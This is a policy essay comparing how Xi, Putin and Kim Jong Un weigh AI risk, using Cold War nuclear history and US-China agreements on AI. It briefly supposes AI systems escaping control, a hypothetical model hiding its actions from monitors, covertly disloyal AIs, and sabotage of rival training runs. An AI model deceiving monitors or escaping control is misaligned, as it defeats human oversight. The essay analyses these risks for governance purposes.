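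Xi met Trump in Washington on 24 September. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese account of the talks, in which Xi says that the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that humans must stay in control, and Trump replies that AI "concerns the future of humanity". Hours before the meeting, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Earlier that month he had called fears about AI a hoax. At least in public, Trump, an elected president, spoke about the danger more lightly than Xi did.

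Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) notes that the talks ended without a formal AI agreement. But the governments did agree to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both commitments. The White House used almost the same words, except that it wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on preventing crises. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) calls the one-page Chinese statement light on details.

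Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The fullest American account came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the interview, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account of the meeting.

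| Subject | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Xi said that AI should always remain under human control | Both presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions |
| Military use | No mention | AI should not be autonomous in major military actions |
| Other safeguards | Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks | The agreement also required other safeguards, which Bessent did not specify |
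| Form | Written, published the same day | Spoken remarks |

The agreement Bessent described does not appear in Xinhua's written account of the talks. Xi may well have agreed to it, since it is close to what his government says elsewhere. But either government could easily deny an agreement known from a television interview.

Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, first saying that humans should be involved in "any" military decisions made with AI, and later that no "major" military operation should begin without a human. The second version would allow a drone to choose its own targets in a small attack, or even in a large one that a general had ordered. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

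The two countries continued to compete. The United States tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved afterwards. Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks.

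### Chinese rules and weapons

China has stricter rules for AI companies than Russia or North Korea is known to have. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to keep it from producing content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

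A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks that the assessors look for, including subversion, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. The company must prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The list does not include the risk that a model might escape its developers' control.

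Chinese officials know about that danger. Their AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, discusses loss of human control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but companies have no legal duty to follow it. The 2023 rules do not cover models that companies develop but do not offer to the public, so a laboratory could run a powerful system internally without passing the assessment. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 calls in general terms for better monitoring of AI risks.

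The rules therefore protect the party's control of information much better than they protect anyone from an AI catastrophe. This does not prove that Xi thinks catastrophe is unlikely, because his officials already know how to censor, while no government has a reliable test for loss of control over AI.

Xi wants the army to adopt AI quickly. In his report to the 2022 party congress, he called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities", and the September 2025 parade in Beijing included uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles. The next month, Reuters reported that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a vehicle that uses a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and can drive itself on support missions at 50 kilometres an hour. Reuters also described a university team who said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds,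 a job they thought would take human planners 48 hours. An officer given that many assessments in under a minute could approve a plan without really checking it, even though a human would still formally be involved in the decision.

### Putin

On 1 September 2017, Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". This is his best-known remark on AI, but most people who quote it leave out the rest, much as they do with Mao's remark about the paper tiger. Putin also said that AI brought threats that were hard to predict, and that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly on it. He promised that Russia would share its knowledge, as it did with nuclear technology. He added that future wars would be fought with drones, and that the side whose drones were destroyed would have to surrender.

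Putin came closest to describing an AI catastrophe in a February 2024 interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. He said that nuclear powers had begun to reach agreements once they realised that careless use of their weapons could make humanity extinct. AI research could not be stopped, he said, any more than gunpowder could, but once people felt a threat from its "unbridled and uncontrolled development", it would be time for an international agreement. This is clearer than any known statement from Xi, though Putin was speaking to an American audience at a time when he wanted to seem reasonable. It also gave him no reason to act yet, because he expected an agreement only after people felt threatened. The first nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow, in 1963, came after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments.

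At home Putin has mostly talked about a different danger, that Russians will depend on foreign AI systems. At an annual AI conference in Moscow in November 2023, he complained that Western models ignored Russian culture and said that letting them dominate in Russia was unacceptable. At the same conference two years later, he said that language models could shape the values of whole nations, called for Russian models, and ordered his officials to set up a central body to direct the work. Dependence on foreign systems would weaken the state's control over what Russians read and believe.

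Russia does little to restrain its AI developers. As of late 2025 it had no general law on AI. Its companies had signed a voluntary code of ethics in 2021, and those testing AI under special legal exemptions had to carry insurance against the harm it might do. Censorship laws apply to chatbots as they do to newspapers. Russia lags well behind the United States and China in building large models, so Putin would lose little at present by strictly limiting dangerous ones, but he has not done so.

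Russia is using AI in its war against Ukraine. In December 2022 Putin told his defence officials to bring AI into decision-making at all levels. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that uses an American-made computing module to find and choose targets on its own. Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to Western parts in Russian weapons, but it did have captured drones to examine. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

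Putin is not known to have matched the promise Xi made in Lima about nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official publicly asked both Russia and China to make it. In November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin together announced agreements in China on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

### Kim Jong Un

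Kim Jong Un is not known to have publicly described AI as a danger. His recorded remarks are about getting more of it. In March 2025 he watched tests of reconnaissance and exploding attack drones that North Korean state media said were equipped with AI. He said drones and AI should have top priority in modernising the armed forces. That September he oversaw another drone test, repeated the point about AI and called for more production.

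State media publish photographs of such tests but no data that outsiders could check, so the photographs are better evidence that Kim wants AI drones than that he has them. "AI" may mean a drone that picks out a tank and attacks it without help, or only one that steers by comparing the ground with stored pictures.

North Korea has no known law on AI safety. Nearly all its developers work for the state, so Kim could restrain them with an order, and outsiders might never hear of it. OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2025 that North Korean operatives had used their models to get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Kim has reason to fear software that could tell his subjects about the outside world, but he can prevent that by keeping them off the internet.

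His silence is hard to interpret. He may not have thought about the dangers, or his advisers may not have told him about them. He may also see no benefit in discussing them, since other governments are not asking him to negotiate about AI and he has no AI system that could frighten the Americans as his nuclear weapons do.

### Dangers they name and dangers they leave out

| Danger | Xi | Putin | Kim |
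|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human control | Named often, in general terms | Named in 2024, as something to regulate later | No known statement |
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Named since 2023 | Not a main theme | No known statement |
| Threats to the regime | Covered by binding rules on content | Named as foreign influence on Russian values | No known statement |
| Falling behind other countries | Named often | Named often | Implied by his calls for more AI |
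| A disaster caused by his own government's AI | Not named | Not named | Not named |

Khrushchev admitted to his colleagues that his Berlin policy carried some risk of war, and he put a figure on it. None of these three has publicly said anything similar about his own AI programme. They may have done so in private, as Khrushchev did. Historians learned of his estimate only decades later.

The United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents before any emergency comparable to the Cuban missile crisis, whereas Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after that crisis. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown that it would use the AI channel under pressure. In 1969 a Chinese operator refused to connect the Soviet premier to Mao, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister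 declined a call from the American defense secretary.

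## What carries over from nuclear weapons to AI

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 resembles the Cold War hotline, one of many nuclear-age ideas that people now propose for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for such lessons. Their proposals include inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, a treaty like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and controls on advanced chips like those on uranium. The review groups the works under early development, strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules, and has no heading for how individual rulers judged the danger.

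Critics of the comparison say that the two technologies differ too much. A nuclear weapon is a physical object with one purpose, whereas AI is software that has many uses, changes quickly and comes mostly from private companies. Some critics add that Hiroshima gave governments a shared view of the nuclear danger, and that they have no such shared view of AI. Hatz accepts most of these differences but argues that nuclear history can still supply useful concepts and show what will not work. A difference between the technologies matters for predicting a ruler's behavior only if it changes what he fears, what information reaches him or what he can do about the danger.

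### When the leaders drew back

Khrushchev took his missiles out of Cuba, Mao stopped shelling Jinmen and later agreed to talks with Moscow, and Kim Il Sung let the inspectors stay in 1994. Each man could picture the danger, Khrushchev and Mao from nuclear tests and Kim mainly from an earlier war, and each would have been among the victims, along with his government. They all faced opponents that had made threats and could offer terms. They could also back down within days, and doing so made war less likely.

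These cases are too few to show that a ruler retreats only when all four conditions are met. But most of the conditions were missing during the famine of 1959 to 1961, and Mao kept his policies for well over a year after the first alarming reports.

An AI catastrophe could result from deliberate misuse, such as someone using a model to design a pathogen or shut down a country's power grid. It could also be an accident in which a system people rely on fails badly, for example by reporting a missile attack that isn't happening. Or a system could escape human control and pursue its own aims.

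### Seeing the danger beforehand

Khrushchev learned what hydrogen bombs do from scientists, who had test results. A ruler thinking about AI misuse has similar evidence in past epidemics and blackouts, though he may doubt that AI makes them more likely. He also knows about industrial accidents, but nobody has seen a machine take control from a government.

That danger is also harder to test for. Nuclear scientists could explode a bomb on an empty atoll and measure the fallout. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. Developers can test the first generation, but they cannot repeatedly run the later stages at full scale, because a failed test could itself be the catastrophe.

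Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues relate that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. They fear that governments racing each other would accept at least a 10 percent risk of losing control of AI, which is about 33,000 times Compton's limit or more. The physicists could calculate their risk from known laws of nature, but experts disagree about the risk of losing control of AI, so a ruler who consults them can choose the opinion he likes.

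Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) argues that international coordination on AI is close to impossible for now, and that governments and companies should prepare to act after a crisis. This plan depends on a crisis frightening enough to change minds but small enough that people can still respond. The American hydrogen bomb test of March 1954 met both conditions. An AI-assisted attack or an accident might too, but a small escape by an AI won't necessarily come before a serious one.

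Rulers could also draw the wrong lesson from dangerous incidents that end well. North Korean officials concluded from the *Pueblo* affair that the United States would not retaliate, and they became bolder. A ruler whose engineers had contained several misbehaving AI systems might decide that the engineers would always succeed.

### Who would be hurt

A ruler has most to fear from an AI that escapes human control, because he could lose everything. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators* that dictatorships are especially exposed to this danger. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face Congress, the courts, the states and the press. An AI that learned to manipulate a dictator would face fewer obstacles.

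Misuse is different because the ruler may be the one doing it, and he expects the victims to be elsewhere, though he may be wrong. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Bill Drexel's study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017. Russian hackers aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread out of control and reached Russia too. The damage did not threaten Putin personally, and Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine continued. A ruler would find it much harder to ignore a contagious pathogen that spread back to his own country.

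Whether an AI accident would endanger a country's leaders depends on what the system was running. A false missile warning could kill them by setting off a war. A failure in a hospital or a chemical plant would mostly kill people they never meet, as the famine in China under Mao did.

A ruler may not be deterred even if he knows that he would be among the victims. McDermott asks whether a narcissistic leader with a painful terminal illness would care that a war would kill everyone else. She also suggests that excessive optimism may lead a ruler to misjudge new technology. Those worries apply to both nuclear weapons and AI, but AI also offers rulers something to gain. Khrushchev had concluded by 1956 that nobody could win a nuclear war, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues think that the first country to control a superintelligence might dominate all the others, and that AI surveillance might make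 a dictatorship impossible to overthrow.

This changes the arithmetic. As with nuclear war, a ruler who counts success as a gain of 1 and catastrophe as a loss of 99 should press on only if the risk is below 1 percent, provided that holding back costs him nothing. Now suppose he believes that a rival will win if he holds back, and he counts that as a loss of 20. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, he should press on whenever

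(1 − *p*) − 99*p* > −20,

which means any risk below 21 percent. He fears the catastrophe exactly as much as before. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this way of thinking to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

### Somebody to bargain with

Khrushchev could negotiate with Kennedy by letter. A government that misuses AI against another state also has an opponent who can threaten it and negotiate with it, provided the victim can identify the attacker. Terrorists may have no territory to threaten and no interest in a deal, and after an accident there may be no opponent to negotiate with.

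An escaped AI system would be a kind of opponent no dictator has dealt with. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) points out that even the harshest police methods cannot frighten an AI agent into confessing or obeying. A ruler who has kept his generals in line by arresting them or holding their families responsible would need another method.

A ruler who did not care about AI escaping human control might still stop a project if he feared that a foreign rival would sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each government expects the others to sabotage any AI project that threatens them. A rival would begin by spying. It could then have insiders or hackers secretly spoil a model's training, attack the data center's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the building. Autocrats understand the threat of foreign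 sabotage very well, even if the danger from AI itself is unfamiliar.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sees some promise in this but doubts it could do more than delay AI development. It warns that sabotage could lead to military escalation. If governments protected their projects well enough against hackers and insiders, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike.

The closest historical precedent for threatening to attack data centers is the Soviet threat to China's nuclear sites in 1969. That threat led China to negotiate, but it also led Lin Biao to put the missile force on alert, and China kept its nuclear programme. Kim Jong Un already fears a strike on his leadership and might well mistake an attack on a data center for the start of such a strike.

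The terms of an agreement matter too. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable. China's complaints about American chip controls resemble the Soviet objection, so Beijing may be willing to bargain about AI but refuse any agreement that leaves it permanently behind.

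### A way back

Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles on 28 October 1962, and his troops had dismantled the launch sites three days later. A ruler could stop an AI training run in minutes, but he would find it harder than Khrushchev did to prove that he had stopped. The Americans could watch the missiles leave Cuba from aircraft and ships, whereas a government could announce a halt and keep a copy of the model. Some of the researchers Hatz reviews think inspectors could verify a halt by monitoring the chips instead of the software.

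Retreat gets harder with time. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect armies and economies to become so dependent on AI that switching it off would be a disaster. After an AI escapes, there might be no safer arrangement to return to.

During the Cuban missile crisis, fear peaked while it was still possible to back down. Backing away from an AI system that might escape is easiest early on, when there is the least evidence that doing so is necessary.

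| Condition | Deliberate misuse | Accident | Escape from human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler can picture the danger | Partly, from epidemics and earlier cyberattacks | Partly, from other industries | Fails so far |
| He would be among the victims | Often fails, because he expects the victims to be elsewhere | Depends on what the system runs | Holds, if he believes the warning |
| An opponent warns him and can bargain | Holds between states, if the victim can trace the attack | Fails | Fails for the AI itself; a rival government might step in |
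| He can retreat quickly | Holds until a pathogen or model spreads | Usually holds, unless too much depends on the system | Holds beforehand, fails afterwards |

### Why autocrats might be more careful

Autocrats spend much of their time keeping others from gaining power, and a very capable AI could look like another rival. Political Wire's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing is taking "extraordinary steps" to control AI for this reason. Companies have to test chatbots before release and filter politically sensitive material out of the training data, according to Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*.

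At the 2026 World AI Forum, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects this and other encouraging Chinese statements. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and it chose statements that favour cooperation.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a more specific threat to rulers, which is that whoever builds an AI system might secretly train it to serve someone other than the ruler. A ruler who keeps warheads away from his own missile troops would probably take this risk seriously.

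But a ruler who fears a disloyal AI also has a reason to want a loyal one. Forethought notes that even dictators depend on other people to stay in power, and that AI workers could be loyal to one man alone. Way and Weeks see protection without a strong army as an attraction of nuclear weapons. AI could have the same attraction, and it could also replace some officers altogether. A ruler might therefore test very carefully whom a system obeys, and much less carefully whether anyone could still control it once it became more capable. Checking that a chatbot gives approved answers about the party's history, for example, does not test for this kind of control.

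Autocrats also have more power to stop work by decree. When Khrushchev decided to withdraw the missiles from Cuba, nobody in the Presidium tried to keep them there. Chinese regulators halted the share sale of the financial company Ant Group in November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin. An American president who wanted to stop a private laboratory would probably have to defend the order in court.

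Orders do not always work, however. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a forum post about a proposed AI treaty, uses cases from Chinese technology, finance and energy policy to show how enforcement can fail. Bitcoin mining, like AI training, needs buildings full of computers. China banned it in 2021, but Cambridge researchers estimated that by January 2022 about a fifth of the world's mining was happening there again. A large AI training run would be harder to hide than scattered mining sites, at least from a government that was looking for it.

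The ruler must also want to stop. Khrushchev used the same authority to order the missiles to Cuba in May 1962 as he did to withdraw them in October.

### Why they might be less careful

The main counterargument is that autocrats do not hear bad news. McDermott expects this to be worse with AI than with older technologies, because few people understand AI and personalist rulers choose advisers for loyalty instead of competence. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, a working paper, models how the problem grows. Repression makes a dictator safer for the moment but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore cares more about loyalty when he appoints people, gets worse advice and makes more mistakes.

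*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI could make a ruler's information even worse. Democratic governments learn about their mistakes from elections, opposition parties and the press. An autocrat may hope that algorithms can tell him what his people think without any of these. But if the police train a system on their own arrest records to find dissidents, it will look for the kinds of people they already arrest, and its results will seem to confirm their suspicions. Officials can also corrupt the data. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, local authorities in Wuhan punished a doctor who raised the alarm, and they kept reporting no new cases until their political meetings were over.

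A simple calculation shows how misleading silence can be. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is unsafe. Engineers who can speak freely would raise the alarm 90 percent of the time if it were unsafe and 20 percent of the time if it were safe. If they say nothing, the chance that it is unsafe falls to

0.10 × 0.10 ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 0.014,

or about 1.4 percent. Now suppose that fear stops nine out of ten of those alarms. Silence then leaves the chance at about 9 percent, almost where it began. A ruler who does not realise that his engineers are afraid will think the model more than six times safer than it is.

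Autocrats do get some bad news. Soviet physicists told Khrushchev about the hydrogen bomb within weeks of the American test, and Mikoyan warned him about Cuba before the missiles left. China's technical experts have also spoken up about AI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework as a thorough account of how they and policy advisers see the risks. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that Xi came to recognise that officials had distorted the results of his antipoverty campaign by moving villagers into city apartments. But he found out afterwards, which would be too late if the mistake were an AI system that nobody could switch off.

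Secrecy about accidents is a related problem. Foreign Affairs' *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023) notes that the worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War happened at a power station, not in a confrontation like the Cuban Missile Crisis. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and released about 400 times as much radiation as the Hiroshima bomb. Lyman (2026), in *Why Is the US So Anxious to Unlearn the Lessons*, blames secrecy above all, but also lists bad design, broken rules and the lack of an independent regulator among the causes.

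Investigators also found that dissenting views went unheard and that plants did not learn from one another's experience, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Three years before the Chernobyl explosion, engineers starting up a similar reactor in Lithuania noticed that lowering the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly raise its power. The designers had not corrected the fault at Chernobyl when operators lowered the rods there.

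Khrushchev's government hid a nuclear accident. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak in the Urals, and officials moved about 10,000 people out of the area over the next two years. Moscow did not admit what had happened until 1989. It could not hide Chernobyl for nearly as long, because a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days after the accident. A government could more easily hide an AI system's near-escape from a laboratory, because there would be no fallout for other countries to detect.

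Drexel and Caleb Withers draw on this kind of history in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024). They argue that an AI catastrophe is especially likely to begin in China because the party is pushing AI forward quickly, has handled earlier crises badly and censors news of accidents. Drexel's co-author Hannah Kelley calls the result "disaster amnesia" in China Russia Report's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*. She says that about 80 percent of Chinese people are more hopeful than worried about AI, compared with about 35 percent of Americans.

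This evidence is stronger against censorship than against one-man rule. The Soviet Union was a party dictatorship in 1986, and Mikhail Gorbachev had been its leader for only thirteen months. A ruler may hide an accident from the public and still learn from it himself. Companies in democracies also have reasons to hide their failures, though journalists, courts and former employees make this harder.

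Prestige can also make a ruler less careful. *Promethean Rivalry* stresses the prestige the superpowers attached to nuclear weapons and space flight, and Khrushchev was very proud of Sputnik. A leader who has publicly promised to lead the world in AI will find it embarrassing to slow down. Drexel and Withers add that countries slightly behind in a technological race tend to take the biggest risks to catch up.

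Prestige can favour caution too, if other countries admire a government for its safety rules. It also affects elected leaders, since the Americans went to the Moon largely for prestige. Drexel's advice to extend the American lead as far as possible is hard to reconcile with the point about countries that are behind. He answers that near equality with an uncooperative China would be worse, because each side would lower its standards. In some of the modelling in Hatz's review, closely matched competitors are also particularly dangerous. The size of the lead therefore matters, but nobody knows how large it would have to be for a rival to give up instead of gambling.

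Finally, few people in a personalist regime can object to a dangerous project and keep their jobs. McDermott recommends that leaders consider why they might be wrong, appoint somebody to argue the other side, and compare their predictions with what happens. She thinks personalist rulers need this most and are least likely to do it. But she also describes how President Carter planned the 1980 mission to rescue American hostages in Iran. He held the decisive meetings when he knew that his secretary of state, who opposed the mission, could not attend. The mission failed and the secretary of state resigned. American officials have the advantage of being able to resign in protest and go on with their lives, but this did not stop Carter from going ahead with the mission.

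### A warning without a crisis

Suppose the head of a state laboratory tells a ruler that the lab's newest model may be unsafe. In a few tests, the model hid what it was doing from the people monitoring it. The engineers put the chance of losing control at between 1 and 20 percent if the army connects the model to military networks, and they want six months to investigate. No foreign government has noticed anything. Apart from those tests, the model works extremely well.

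| | October 1962 | The unsafe model |
|---|---|---|
| How the ruler learns of the danger | The American president goes on television | A subordinate reports some odd test results |
| What he knows about the harm | Hydrogen bomb tests have shown what each weapon can do | Estimates of the risk differ twentyfold |
| Who would be among the victims | Khrushchev, his government and millions of Soviet citizens | The ruler and perhaps everyone else, if the engineers are right |
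| Deadline | An American attack could come within days | None |
| Who offers terms | Kennedy promises not to invade Cuba and to remove missiles from Turkey | Nobody |
| What stopping costs | The missiles and some prestige | Six months, and perhaps the lead over a rival |
| Who opposes stopping | Castro, but nobody in the Presidium | Probably the army, which wants the model |
| How he knows that stopping worked | The Americans end the blockade | He may never know |

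The most important difference may be that a ruler with an unsafe AI model faces no deadline. In 1962 the Presidium met at ten at night because Kennedy was about to speak. The ruler with the unsafe model can put off his decision until next week while the army goes on preparing to use the model. He also gets nothing in return for stopping. Khrushchev could tell his colleagues that he had saved Cuba, but this ruler would have to say that he had given up six months to prevent something that might never have happened.

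An autocrat deciding whether to stop an AI project has some advantages over Khrushchev. Nobody has challenged him in public, so he can stop without humiliation. No foreign forces are close enough to start a war by mistake, and he has time to ask a second laboratory to repeat the tests. If he is suspicious by nature, learning that an AI has been deceiving his people might alarm him more than any estimate of the risk.

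His position is closer to Khrushchev's before the Cuban crisis than during it. The scientists who warned Khrushchev about the hydrogen bomb in 1954 had no ultimatum to back them up, and neither did Mikoyan when he objected to the Cuban plan in 1962. Khrushchev took more than a year to fully accept the scientists' warning, and he dismissed Mikoyan's objection.
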